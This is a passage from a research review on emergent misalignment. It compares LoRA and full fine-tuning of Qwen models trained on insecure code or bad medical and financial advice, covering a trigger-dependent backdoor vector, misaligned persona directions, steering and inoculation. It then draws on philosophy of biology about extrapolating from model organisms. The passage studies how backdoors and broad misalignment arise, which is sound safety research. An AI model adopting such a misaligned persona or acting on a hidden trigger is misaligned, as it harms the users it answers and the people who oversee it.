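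In Risk Backdoor, a constant vector made the model's behaviour depend on the trigger, with nearly perfect accuracy on new examples like the training data. The vector seems to work by changing what the last token attends to, so that the token collects information from the trigger only when the trigger is present. Restoring the base model's attention queries at that token stopped the backdoor from working. Neither the vectors nor the adapters made the model report having a backdoor, so this task shows that a constant vector can learn a conditional behaviour, but not that it generalises as broadly as full fine-tuning.

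### Insecure code under LoRA and full fine-tuning

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) compares restricted fine-tuning with full fine-tuning, a comparison missing from the work on out-of-context reasoning. It studies emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered by training models to write code with security flaws.

Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B, in both its base and instruction-tuned versions, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. As a control, they trained other copies on the same requests answered with secure code. They trained each copy with either a rank-32 LoRA on all linear layers or full fine-tuning. They then sampled 800 answers per model to eight general questions. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer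 counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Each entry in the table pools 3,200 answers from four seeds.

| Starting model | Method | Misaligned after insecure code | Misaligned after secure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | LoRA | 3.41% | 0.09% |
| Instruction-tuned | Full fine-tuning | 0.34% | 0.19% |
| Base | LoRA | 1.84% | 0.44% |
| Base | Full fine-tuning | 0.06% | 0.09% |

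LoRA produced ten times as many misaligned answers as full fine-tuning in the instruction-tuned model. Across the five seeds that Drake and Eberstadt ran, LoRA's rate varied from 0.12% to 5.50%, and one seed showed no effect. No fully fine-tuned model exceeded 0.75%.

The two methods differed in training software and learning rate as well as in which weights could change, so Drake and Eberstadt repeated the LoRA training with the software and learning rate used for full fine-tuning. The model still gave misaligned answers 3.50% of the time. In a single comparison on a related model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, LoRA also led to a higher rate of misaligned answers, with 16 out of 400 compared with 1 out of 160 for full fine-tuning.

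Training loss doesn't explain the gap either. In the shared software, LoRA ended with a loss of about 0.16 and full fine-tuning with a loss of 0.20 to 0.22. A lower learning rate brought full fine-tuning's loss down to 0.159, but only 0.75% of its answers were misaligned. Studies that varied only LoRA training had given some reason to expect that models with equal loss would be similarly misaligned, but that doesn't hold between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

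The tenfold ratio probably overstates the difference, because fully tuned models often answered general questions with code, which can't count as misaligned. In the run with the first seed, 702 of the 800 answers were code and 87 were coherent prose. One of the 87 was misaligned (1.1%), compared with 6.1% of coherent prose answers under LoRA. With so few answers, the true rate for full fine-tuning could be from about 0.2% to 6%. Lower learning rates gave more prose, of which 7 out of 429 answers (1.6%) and 6 out of 196 (3.1%) were misaligned. Among prose answers, the misalignment rate was therefore between two and six times as high under LoRA as under full fine-tuning.

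Drake and Eberstadt also asked the fully tuned Coder model to reason before answering, which raised the share of answers in prose to about 90%. At most 1.8% of the coherent prose answers were misaligned, so this model's tendency to answer in code wasn't masking a large effect.

### The rank ladder

If restriction causes the broad effect, a tighter restriction should increase it. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the share of misaligned answers was 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Among coherent prose answers, it fell from 15.8% to 3.1%. Rank also affects how far an adapter trains in a fixed number of steps, so the apparent smooth approach to full fine-tuning may partly reflect differences in training progress. Drake and Eberstadt repeated the two extremes with other learning rates.

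| Rank | Learning rate | Final training loss | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.254 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.198 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.179 | 3.8% | 19.6% |
| 64 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.155 | 5.1% | 8.1% |
| 64 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.145 | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| 64 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.142 | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Before running these tests, they predicted that a rank-1 adapter would produce more misalignment than a rank-64 one at every learning rate. The prediction failed at the lowest learning rate, where the rank-1 adapter learned nothing. They now attribute the differences in misalignment to rank and learning rate together.

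The six runs also fit an explanation in which rank has no special role. Misalignment might appear partway through learning the task and fade as the adapter learns it better. As loss decreases across the runs, the share of prose answers that are misaligned rises to 19.6% and then falls to 1.7%. Two other results don't fit this pattern. The rank-32 adapter had a loss of at most 0.144, but 6.6% of its prose answers were misaligned. Full fine-tuning had a loss of 0.20, which should have put its rate close to the peak, but its rate was near zero, so it doesn't behave like an adapter that has trained for longer.

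The decline at low loss may also be specific to this setting. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, which used only LoRA, misalignment mostly kept rising as training loss fell, for example in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct trained on risky financial advice.

The result at each rank comes from one seed, which is a serious weakness because misalignment in rank-32 runs ranged from 0.12% to 5.50%. The trend across ranks disappeared in smaller models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, where misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank.

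*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* gives another reason for caution about the smaller models. In a 14-billion-parameter model, LoRA training on insecure code led to 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers, while training on similar code presented as educational material led to 4.5 to 8.0%. At that size, the harmful intent implied by the data didn't increase broad misalignment.

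### Movement towards and away from a persona

To see what the two methods changed inside the model, Drake and Eberstadt computed a "persona direction" from LoRA models that had become misaligned. This is the average activation on misaligned answers minus the average activation on aligned answers. The direction has some causal effect, since adding it to models that shared only their pretraining with those LoRA models produced 2.8% misaligned answers, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

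They then measured the cosine between this direction and each tuned model's average activation shift, first on the answers they had derived the direction from, and later on an independent set of 200 answers that the original instruction-tuned model had given to other questions. These are the results for the instruction-tuned model, each from one seed.

| Update | Cosine on original answers | Cosine on independent answers |
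|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | +0.17 | −0.03 |
| Rank 32 | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Rank 64 | +0.05 | −0.08 |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.10 | −0.21 |

On the original answers, LoRA moved the activations towards the persona and full fine-tuning moved them away. On the independent answers, every update moved them away, but LoRA moved them less far than full fine-tuning did. In the base model, LoRA moved them towards the persona and full fine-tuning moved them away on both sets of answers.

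Even at the largest positive cosine, 0.17, only about 3% of the shift's squared length lies along the persona direction. The movement away from that direction under full fine-tuning also depends little on whether the training code is insecure. Across four seeds and on the original answers, the cosine averaged −0.073 after training on insecure code and −0.065 on secure code.

Drake and Eberstadt looked for the same pattern in the weights. For a weight change ΔW that writes to a residual stream of d dimensions, and a persona direction p of length 1, they calculated

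enrichment = ‖pᵀΔW‖² / (‖ΔW‖² / d)

where ‖ΔW‖² is the sum of the squared weight changes. A random direction would give 1 on average. In the instruction-tuned model, enrichment was 3.68 for LoRA on insecure code and 1.71 for LoRA on secure code. For full fine-tuning it was 1.43 and 1.45. Since d is 5,120 here, an enrichment of 3.68 still puts only 0.07% of the squared weight change along the persona direction.

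This result could be circular, because the direction came from LoRA models trained on insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt therefore built a second persona vector without any fine-tuning, by comparing the instruction-tuned model's activations under system prompts that told it to be evil or ethical. At one strength, this vector made 11.5% of the model's answers misaligned. They had predicted that LoRA's weight changes would concentrate along it too, but enrichment was between 1.04 and 1.49 for every model. The concentration in the weights may therefore be specific to the direction taken from the LoRA models.

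A weight update can also use a persona without writing along its direction. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, preventing weight updates from writing along a persona subspace left misalignment at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the constraint. Other weight changes evidently produced the same behaviour through the later layers.

### Bad medical advice

With a different dataset, full fine-tuning generalised broadly too. Drake and Eberstadt trained the same models on 7,049 examples of bad medical advice. After full fine-tuning, 22.1% of the instruction-tuned model's answers and 21.3% of the base model's were misaligned. After LoRA, the figures were 25.1% and 28.5%. Training on good medical advice produced at most 1% misaligned answers. Each figure comes from a single seed.

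A LoRA surrogate would thus have correctly predicted broad misalignment from medical advice but wrongly predicted it from insecure code. The surrogate misbehaves in both cases, so its behaviour doesn't show which prediction is wrong.

Full fine-tuning gave a misalignment rate of 13.9% on risky financial advice and 6.4% on extreme sports advice. How openly harmful the training text is doesn't explain these rates. Sports advice was rated the most openly harmful, followed by financial and then medical advice, but medical advice led to the most misalignment and sports advice to the least.

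LoRA and full fine-tuning could produce similar rates of misalignment for different reasons. In the model fully fine-tuned on medical advice, removing its own persona direction cut misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, but removing the direction taken from LoRA on insecure code didn't reduce it. The two models had trained on different data, which may explain the negative result. A closer test would use a direction from LoRA trained on the same medical advice.

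### A borrowed persona or a narrow solution?

Drake and Eberstadt explain these results by two properties, the capacity of the update and the distance between the training task and broad misbehaviour. The explanation runs as follows:

1. The model already has a misaligned persona direction before fine-tuning, and moving along it makes insecure code somewhat more probable.
2. A tightly constrained update borrows this direction because it is a cheap way to lower the loss. The direction also affects answers that have nothing to do with code.
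3. Full fine-tuning has enough freedom to build a solution that operates only on code.
4. Bad medical advice is closer to general misbehaviour, so any method that learns it also misbehaves elsewhere.

The loss gives some support to the idea of a shortcut. In the original instruction-tuned model, moving activations towards the persona lowered the loss on insecure code with a slope of −0.52, while moving them in a random direction gave a slope near zero. After full fine-tuning on insecure code, the slope towards the persona was only −0.004, as if the shortcut no longer helped. After full fine-tuning on sports, financial and medical advice, the size of the slope was 0.106, 0.130 and 0.150 respectively. The four datasets therefore rank in the same order by slope size as by misalignment, which had a 1 in 24 chance of happening at random.

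Interventions on LoRA training are stronger evidence. Drake and Eberstadt removed the persona direction from the activations throughout training on insecure code. In the first of three seeds, 2.0% of coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction, and the other two seeds showed the same pattern. They also tried inoculation, in which text added to the training prompts described the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise. Misalignment fell from about 5% to zero in all three seeds.

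The model showed no sign of adopting the persona early in full fine-tuning and dropping it later. During training on insecure code, misalignment didn't exceed 0.75% at any of the eight points measured, even at step 11, when most answers were still prose. Keeping only the largest components of the final weight change also revealed no movement towards the persona.

The claim about capacity is less well supported. Even at rank 1, an adapter on every linear layer of this model can change each of 448 matrices separately. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, 10.3% of the coherent code from the rank-1 adapter was insecure, compared with 10.2% from the rank-64 adapter. When Drake and Eberstadt removed the persona direction during training, the rank-32 adapter still wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% in the random control. Low-rank adapters can therefore learn much of the narrow task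 without the persona. Training may still favour the persona because it is easier to find.

Another difficulty is that moving towards the persona also lowered the loss on secure code, with a slope of −0.37, yet LoRA on secure code produced almost no misalignment. So a model won't necessarily learn a shortcut in training just because the shortcut lowers the loss.

Drake and Eberstadt also tested whether full fine-tuning avoids the persona because its weight changes are large. They penalised distance from the original weights, and misalignment stayed at or below 1.12%. But the share of insecure code fell from 9.9% to 1.1% with the weakest penalty and to zero with stronger ones. These models had hardly learned the task, so they provide little evidence about what a small full update would do if it did learn the task.

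Distance is the least developed part of the explanation. The direct measure barely separated medical advice from code, with a confidence interval of 0.0002 to 0.036 for the difference, so the explanation can easily accommodate exceptions. For example, insecure code misaligns GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, although the published account doesn't say whether training changed all of its weights. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that code may lie closer to misbehaviour in GPT-4o, but nobody outside OpenAI can measure that.

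*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* provides independent evidence that distance plays some role. It found that insecure code was much farther from the test questions than medical, financial or sports advice. The researchers also rewrote datasets as either advice or code while keeping their content, and the code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average.

The difference between datasets matters for anyone using a surrogate to find a remedy. Removing the persona direction during LoRA training on insecure code reduced misalignment. Steering away from a persona direction during full fine-tuning on medical advice raised misalignment from 19.2% to 28.4% on average over three seeds, while using random directions instead lowered it to 12.0%. In the 7-billion-parameter model, misalignment rose from 24% to 50%. The data, the training method and the intervention all differ between the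 two cases, so we can't attribute the reversal to LoRA alone.

### Is there one persona to borrow?

The explanation depends on a persona that exists before fine-tuning and affects many topics. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* looked for one in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct without fine-tuning it. The model processed the same answers after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful, so the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. The directions found for medicine, finance, sports and code overlapped by 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.001 expected for random subspaces.

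Adding this shared subspace to the untouched model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. Removing it throughout LoRA training on bad advice reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace left it at 27.5%. But removing the shared subspace also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was trained on, so the intervention may have removed its ability to play any bad character, including the one that gives this advice. Removing the subspace only after training eliminated about a third of the misalignment, so either the finished model had other ways to produce misaligned answers or the later intervention was weaker.

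*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* argues against a single persona. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised them to 15.28%.

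These results are compatible if different datasets use different parts of a larger subspace. Drake and Eberstadt reached a similar view. After correcting for general correlations among activations, they found a cosine of 0.27 between the directions from code and medical advice, and cosines of 0.03 to 0.12 for the other pairs of datasets. A real cause of misalignment found in a surrogate trained on one dataset may therefore have little or no effect, or even the opposite effect, in a model trained on another.

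*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* found that models fine-tuned on insecure code tended to give less harmful answers the further a prompt was from the training data (average rank correlation −0.745). When the original models were instead told to be evil, the correlation was only −0.08, so the fine-tuned models don't behave as if they had simply adopted an evil persona. A surrogate that reproduces the overall rate of misalignment could still miss how harmfulness falls with distance from the training data.

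### How much depends on the data and the test?

Adding a constant vector to a model's activations can produce more harmful answers than the fine-tuning from which the vector was derived. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code with LoRA. They averaged the resulting change in activations over 6,000 coding prompts and added three times that average to the base model's activations. On two sets of harmful requests, the steered model gave coherent, harmful answers more often than the fine-tuned one, and its answers contained fewer traces of code. Averaging seems to have preserved the broad part of the change better than the narrow, code-specific part, though the extra strength could explain the higher rate of harmful answers.

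The vector came from a tuned model, so this experiment is closer to imitation than to training a surrogate on the same objective. It also tested whether a model complies with harmful requests, which is a different behaviour from the one tested in the studies above. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that LoRA models could misbehave on harmless questions without a strong effect on StrongREJECT, one of the two sets that Cao and colleagues used. A surrogate and a fully tuned model could therefore agree on one of these tests and differ on the other.

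Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice with both rank-1 and rank-32 LoRA, and both produced broad misalignment. They then switched to safe advice, and about 40 examples seemed to realign the models, which stayed aligned even when training returned to risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, the models could become misaligned again, so the apparent permanence of the realignment had depended on the difference in length.

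They also checked a supposed sign of misalignment inside the adapter. Turner and colleagues had reported that a rank-1 adapter's direction turns sharply at about the time misalignment appears. To look for such turns, Rao and colleagues compared the adapter vector v at step t with its values five steps earlier and later:

turn = cosine between (vₜ₊₅ − vₜ) and (vₜ₋₅ − vₜ)

The measure is −1 for a straight path and +1 for a complete reversal. It peaked near step 200, but the peak didn't coincide with a change in the model's answers, and later phases of training had many peaks and troughs. A rank-1 adapter is simple enough to follow step by step, but in this case its most obvious change in direction was a poor guide to the model's behaviour.

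In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters on harmful answers to twelve kinds of prompt, combining three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Misalignment spread more readily to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same topic. For example, a model trained to give bad medical tutoring was more likely to misbehave when tutoring in finance than when summarising medical text.

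This suggests a more concrete version of the distance explanation. The eight questions in Drake and Eberstadt's test resemble requests for advice more than requests for code in their form. Training on medical advice may generalise to them under both methods because the task is similar, while training on insecure code has to generalise to a different task. Comparing LoRA and full fine-tuning on Askin and colleagues' grid of topics and tasks could test whether the restriction matters mainly when the task changes.

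## How do biologists justify extrapolating from a model organism?

In the insecure-code experiments, LoRA models became broadly misaligned while fully tuned models hardly did. A researcher who had only the LoRA models couldn't have known that fully tuned models would differ. Biologists face the same difficulty whenever they study one species to learn about another. Aflatoxin B1, a poison from mould that grows on food, causes liver cancer in rats but has much less effect on mice. To learn from these animals whether it causes cancer in people, a researcher has to decide whether rats or mice better predict the human response. Philosophers of biology have debated since the early 1990s what could justify such a decision.

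### What makes an organism a model?

A model organism is a species that biologists study to learn about other species. (AI researchers have borrowed the term for models they deliberately train to show a particular behaviour.) According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), the term gained formal recognition in 2000, when the US National Institutes of Health published a list of eight, including the mouse, the fruit fly and budding yeast. By 2007 the list had grown to thirteen.

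The philosophers Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli describe a model organism by its scope, the range of species it can stand for, and its targets, the features researchers use it to study. On their account, a model organism has a broad scope and many targets, and a research community maintains databases, stock centres and standard methods for it. Other philosophers apply the term to any organism that stands in for another. For example, the squid's giant axon became important in neuroscience because its size made it easy to experiment on, not because squid are especially similar to other animals.

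The biologist Jessica Bolker distinguishes exemplars from surrogates. An exemplar represents a whole group, as the zebrafish does for vertebrate embryos. A surrogate stands in for a particular target, as a rat does for a human in a cancer test. It has to respond to an intervention as the target would, but only in the process under study. A restricted version of fine-tuning is a surrogate in Bolker's sense, with full fine-tuning as its target.

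Biologists also breed laboratory strains to remove natural variation. This makes results easier to reproduce but can make the animals less representative of other populations.

### The extrapolator's circle

The simplest policy is to assume that a result carries over to humans unless there is a reason to think otherwise. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* describes two cases in which this policy would have failed. In one, compactin, the first of the cholesterol-lowering drugs called statins, had almost no effect on blood cholesterol in rats, and the company developing it nearly abandoned it. Its discoverer, Akira Endo, later found that the rat liver responds by making more of the enzyme the drug blocks. Compactin worked in dogs and monkeys, and statins are now a standard way to prevent heart disease.

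The second case was the opposite error. TGN1412 is an antibody that activates immune cells by binding to a surface receptor. The outer part of this receptor has the same sequence in humans as in the monkeys used for testing, and the monkeys tolerated the drug. Researchers then gave six volunteers one five-hundredth of the dose that had been safe in monkeys, and the volunteers had a catastrophic immune reaction. A likely explanation is that the human cells behind the reaction carry the receptor, while the equivalent monkey cells don't. Humans would then have a mechanism in addition to the one researchers had studied, which both species share.

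Extrapolation therefore seems to need evidence that the model and the target share the relevant causes. This leads to a problem that the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. As Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, explains in a review of Steel's 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, researchers use a model because they can't study the target fully. The problem can be set out as an argument:

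1. We study a model because we can't find out directly whether X causes Y in the target.
2. A result from the model carries over only if the relevant causes are similar in the target.
3. To know that they are similar, we have to study how X affects Y in the target.
4. But then we would already know whether X causes Y in the target, and wouldn't need the model.

Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks had raised a similar objection in the 1990s. *Evaluating animal models* credits them with an influential distinction between hypothetical and causal analogue models, although it considers their classification flawed. A hypothetical model only has to suggest ideas to test in humans, while a causal model is itself supposed to be evidence about humans. LaFollette and Shanks argued that this requires the model species and humans to have no causally relevant differences.

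They doubted that animals often meet this condition, because species can perform the same function by different means. Humans and rats both clear phenol from the body mostly by attaching sulphate or glucuronic acid to it. Humans attach sulphate to about 80% of it and glucuronic acid to 12%, while the figures for rats are 45% and 40%. Even a shared mechanism may work differently in each species if it interacts with mechanisms they don't share.

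### Steel's comparative process tracing

Steel accepts that models and targets nearly always differ. In his solution, comparative process tracing, researchers first work out the mechanism in the model stage by stage, then compare it with the target only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ in a way that matters. They can skip many of these stages too if the mechanism has a bottleneck, a late stage through which any effect on the outcome must pass.

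Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, illustrates this with a chain of causes:

exposure → X → A → Z → B → E → cancer

Suppose species are most likely to differ at Z and E, and exposure can cause cancer only through E. If exposure changes E in humans as it does in the animal, researchers don't need to examine Z, because either the earlier stages are alike or their differences don't stop the effect from reaching E. Researchers can therefore learn something about the whole chain by examining only part of it, which is how Steel hopes to avoid the circle.

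He also states conditions under which the inference is valid. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, summarises them for a factor X that promotes an outcome Y in rats. The routes from X to Y in rats must all change Y in the same direction, and the mechanism must be intact in at least some humans. If both conditions hold, X promotes Y in humans. The inference establishes only the direction of the effect, not its size or how many people it reaches.

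Aflatoxin is Steel's main example. People with more exposure to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which is itself a major cause of liver cancer. Deliberately exposing people to aflatoxin would have been unethical, so researchers instead compared how different species process it. AOP-Wiki, a database where toxicologists describe how chemicals cause harm, lists the first steps as activation of the poison in the liver, then DNA damage, then missing or faulty repair of that damage.

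The first phase of metabolism produced the same substance in mice, rats and humans, and did so faster in mice. In the second phase, mice detoxified the substance very effectively, but rats and humans did not. Comparing only the first phase could therefore have wrongly suggested that mice were the most vulnerable. In rat liver cells, the substance attached to DNA, and these cells had unusually many mutations in which a guanine-cytosine pair became an adenine-thymine pair. Human cells grown in the laboratory showed the same kind of mutation. It also appeared in activated cancer genes in exposed rats, but not in unexposed rats. Steel concludes that the rat is a better model for humans than the mouse.

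Trott adds that the human cells had even more of the damaged DNA than the rat cells, which suggests that the effect in rats may be a lower limit for the effect in humans. But he notes that the rat cells were in living animals and the human cells were in a laboratory dish, which might account for some of the difference.

### Does tracing escape the circle?

In *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013) argue that the rat studies were redundant once researchers had the human studies. Researchers knew that both phases were similar in humans because they had studied both in humans. Howick and colleagues raise the same objection to bottlenecks, since researchers have to study the target to learn where its bottlenecks are and what happens after them.

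However, Howick and colleagues also complain that the human study used blood samples in the laboratory and didn't measure any clinical outcome. This weakens their first criticism, because if the human evidence ended with changes in cells, it couldn't show by itself that aflatoxin causes tumours. Researchers could follow rats from exposure to cancer, which provided that link. The rat evidence was therefore useful even after the human studies, although applying it to humans still relied partly on assuming that the step from damaged cells to tumours is similar in rats and humans.

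Their objection about incomplete knowledge is harder to answer. Doctors once had a plausible account of how drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats would prevent sudden death after a heart attack. A trial randomly assigned 1,827 patients to such a drug or a placebo. Two of the drugs increased deaths. After ten months, 4.5% of patients taking either one had died of irregular heartbeats or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% of those on placebo. The drugs had activated a harmful mechanism that nobody had suspected. A bottleneck offers no protection if an intervention can also affect the outcome through an unknown route that bypasses it, as TGN1412 seems to have done in humans.

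Mechanisms can also behave differently outside the laboratory. In laboratory studies, the herbal remedy St John's wort increases the activity of liver enzymes that break down many steroids, but in a clinical study it didn't appear to lower patients' levels of steroid hormones. Howick and colleagues still think knowledge of mechanisms can help doctors decide which patients a trial's result applies to. For example, aspirin helps patients whose stroke came from a blocked artery but may harm those whose stroke came from a burst one, and a brain scan shows which kind a patient has had.

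Khosrowi objects that the aflatoxin case was unusually favourable. Researchers had already observed both the exposure and the cancer in humans, and wanted to know whether the exposure had caused the cancer, which he calls attributive extrapolation. In predictive extrapolation, nobody has yet tried the intervention in the target. For example, free bed nets reduced malaria in one region, and a government wants to know whether they would also reduce it in another. Nets work only if people hang them properly, and some people use them for fishing instead. There are no data on how people in the new region use the nets until someone hands them out. Researchers could still test the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask residents how they would use the nets, but people don't always predict their own behaviour correctly.

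Russo raises a different problem, which is that several mechanisms can produce the same pattern of results. Showing that X promotes Y in the target therefore doesn't show that it does so by the same mechanism as in the model. This matters little to a regulator who only needs to know whether a chemical is dangerous, but much more to someone who studies the model to learn the target's mechanism.

### Extrapolation without tracing

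The philosopher Francesco Guala studied extrapolation in economics. When the US government planned to auction broadcasting licences in the early 1990s, economists tested several auction designs on volunteers in laboratories. The real auction in 1994 turned out as they expected. Guala treats the claim that a laboratory result will hold outside the laboratory as a hypothesis to test like any other. Russo reports Steel's reply that this approach doesn't solve the problem of the circle, because it doesn't specify where and how to compare the two mechanisms.

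Guala (2010), in *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, later called Steel's account the best available, but argued that it is similar to older accounts of reasoning by analogy. He also suggested that some extrapolations may succeed without process tracing. Steel has accepted that process tracing is a form of analogy, so they still disagree mostly about how much detail an analogy needs.

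Biologists can extrapolate without knowing the mechanism by testing several different species. Early experiments showed that feeding cholesterol to rabbits damaged their arteries, and other researchers repeated the result in many other species. Any one species could be misleading because of how it differs from humans, but species that aren't closely related probably differ from humans in different ways, so a result that appears in all of them is unlikely to come from a peculiarity of one. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* calls this robustness analysis.

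The method has limits. Rats and dogs were resistant to the effect of cholesterol on the arteries, and only further work on mechanisms could show whether humans resembled them or rabbits. Even when species agree, humans may have an additional mechanism that the others lack.

### Does shared ancestry justify the inference?

*Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models* (Levy and Currie, 2015) offers a justification that doesn't require directly comparing mechanisms. It contrasts model organisms with theoretical models, such as Vito Volterra's 1920s equations for predator and prey populations. Volterra chose which features of real fish to include in his equations, and could check whether real fisheries had those features. A fruit fly, by contrast, is a sample from the larger class of living things that biologists want to understand, so they have to justify assuming that it is representative.

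Levy and Currie describe two kinds of evidence for extrapolating from a model organism. One is circumstantial. For example, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley discovered how nerve impulses work in squid by measuring the flow of sodium and potassium into and out of the giant axon. Earlier work had shown that changing the concentrations of sodium and potassium had similar effects on nerves and other excitable tissue in many organisms. This broad similarity made it reasonable to expect the detailed mechanism to be similar too.

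The other kind of evidence is shared ancestry. If several related species have a trait, their common ancestor probably had it, and its other descendants probably kept it. For example, biologists have never measured a living colossal squid's metabolism, so they estimated it from smaller squid in the same family and concluded that the animal needs too little food to be a fast-moving hunter. The argument works best for basic processes, which evolution changes slowly. Yeast and humans share much of the chemical pathway that statins act on, although yeast uses it to make a substance other than cholesterol.

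Ancestry supports the inference only for traits that both species inherited from a common ancestor. Biologists call these traits homologous, and call similar traits that evolved separately homoplastic. Ancestry is also a poor guide to traits that evolve quickly, such as how the liver deals with poisons. Rats and mice are close relatives but respond to aflatoxin very differently.

The choice of model organism can also introduce bias. Levy and Currie discuss an argument by Bolker and Rudolf Raff that biologists pick species that are easy to experiment on, and that these species tend to lack common features such as complicated life cycles. Researchers choose restricted fine-tuning for a similar reason, and the simplicity that makes it easy to study may also make it unrepresentative of full fine-tuning.

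Other philosophers think that model organisms represent their targets much as theoretical models do. Ankeny and Leonelli draw on an account by Roman Frigg and James Nguyen, in which a model must refer to a target, display certain features, come with a key that translates these into features of the target, and lead researchers to attribute the translated features to the target. A map's scale is such a key, since it converts centimetres on paper to kilometres on the ground. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lorenzo Sartori refines this account by separating broad keys, which are general assumptions such as that mice resemble humans, from local keys, which translate one specific property into another. Only a local key can support a claim that the model is accurate.

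The two views agree more than they first appear to, because on both, success with one trait does not guarantee success with another. Levy and Currie require evidence that a specimen is representative in the relevant respect, and Sartori requires evidence for each local key.

### The same data and opposite verdicts on mice

Researchers can disagree about whether a model matches its target even when they have data from both. In 2013, Seok and colleagues compared how gene activity changes in people and in mice after burns, injury and exposure to bacterial toxins. According to *Inflammatory findings on species extrapolations* (2013), they examined about 5,000 human genes and found that the correlation with the corresponding mouse genes was "virtually absent". In 2015, Takao and Miyakawa analysed the same datasets and found a highly significant correlation. *Defining the optimal animal model for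 translational research using gene set enrichment analysis* (2016) points out that the first paper concluded that mice mimic human inflammatory diseases "poorly" and the second concluded that they do so "greatly".

According to *Adding robustness to rigor and reproducibility for the three Rs of improving translational medical research* (2023), the two groups had selected different genes. The first used genes that changed in humans, whether or not they changed in mice, while the second used only genes that changed significantly in both species.

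An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 1,000 genes change in human patients, half rising and half falling, all by the same amount. In mice, 800 of these genes don't change. The other 200 all change by a fixed amount, again half rising and half falling. Of those 200, 160 change in the same direction as in humans and 40 in the opposite direction. The correlation between the species is 0.27 across all 1,000 genes but 0.60 across the 200 that change in both. The first figure reflects how much of the human response appears in mice, and the second reflects how consistently the genes that change in both species change in the same direction.

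A researcher who has only mouse data cannot use either figure to judge how far to trust those data. Suppose another 300 genes change in mice but not in humans. The researcher would then see 500 changed genes in mice, of which only 160, or 32%, change in the same direction in humans. Looking only at the 200 genes that change in both species would raise this to 80%, but identifying those genes requires the human data, which brings back the extrapolator's circle.

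Later evidence hasn't settled the matter. *Evidence-Based Translation for the Genomic Responses of Murine Models for the Study of Human Immunity* (2015) notes that more than 150 clinical trials of treatments developed in animals had failed to suppress inflammation in severely injured patients. This fits the pessimistic verdict, although a drug can also fail because of its dose or timing. *Transcriptional Response in a Sepsis Mouse Model Reflects Transcriptional Response in Sepsis Patients* (2022) offers some support for the mouse model. It reports that when mouse cells were exposed to a bacterial toxin, genes linked to sepsis were over-represented among those whose activity changed. This is a fairly weak test, since the same genes could respond in both species but by different amounts or in different directions.

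### Which justification could a surrogate of fine-tuning use?

Ancestry looks like the most promising justification, because a restricted surrogate and a fully tuned model start from the same pretrained weights. Unlike the common ancestor of two species, those weights still exist, so researchers can compare both models with them. Shared ancestry gives good reason to expect that both models retain a feature of the base model, unless training has altered it. But the argument covers only what the models inherited. Fine-tuning makes its changes after the split, so any similarity between those changes is homoplastic, meaning that it arose separately in each model.

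Restricted and full fine-tuning start from the same model, which can make them more likely to change it in similar ways, especially when the changes are small. But the restriction acts on the weight update, which is what the surrogate is used to study. Using mice to study how the human liver detoxifies aflatoxin has the same problem, because mice and humans have much in common but detoxify aflatoxin differently.

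Comparative process tracing would focus on the update itself, the first stage where the surrogate and the fully tuned model are likely to differ. Their base weights and training data match by design, and their loss usually matches closely. The residual stream at the last layer is a natural bottleneck, so if the two models match there on a given set of inputs, they will behave alike on those inputs. But the match wouldn't show that the earlier layers work in the same way, which is Russo's objection. A late bottleneck therefore helps a toxicologist predict an outcome but is much less useful to a researcher trying to understand the mechanism.

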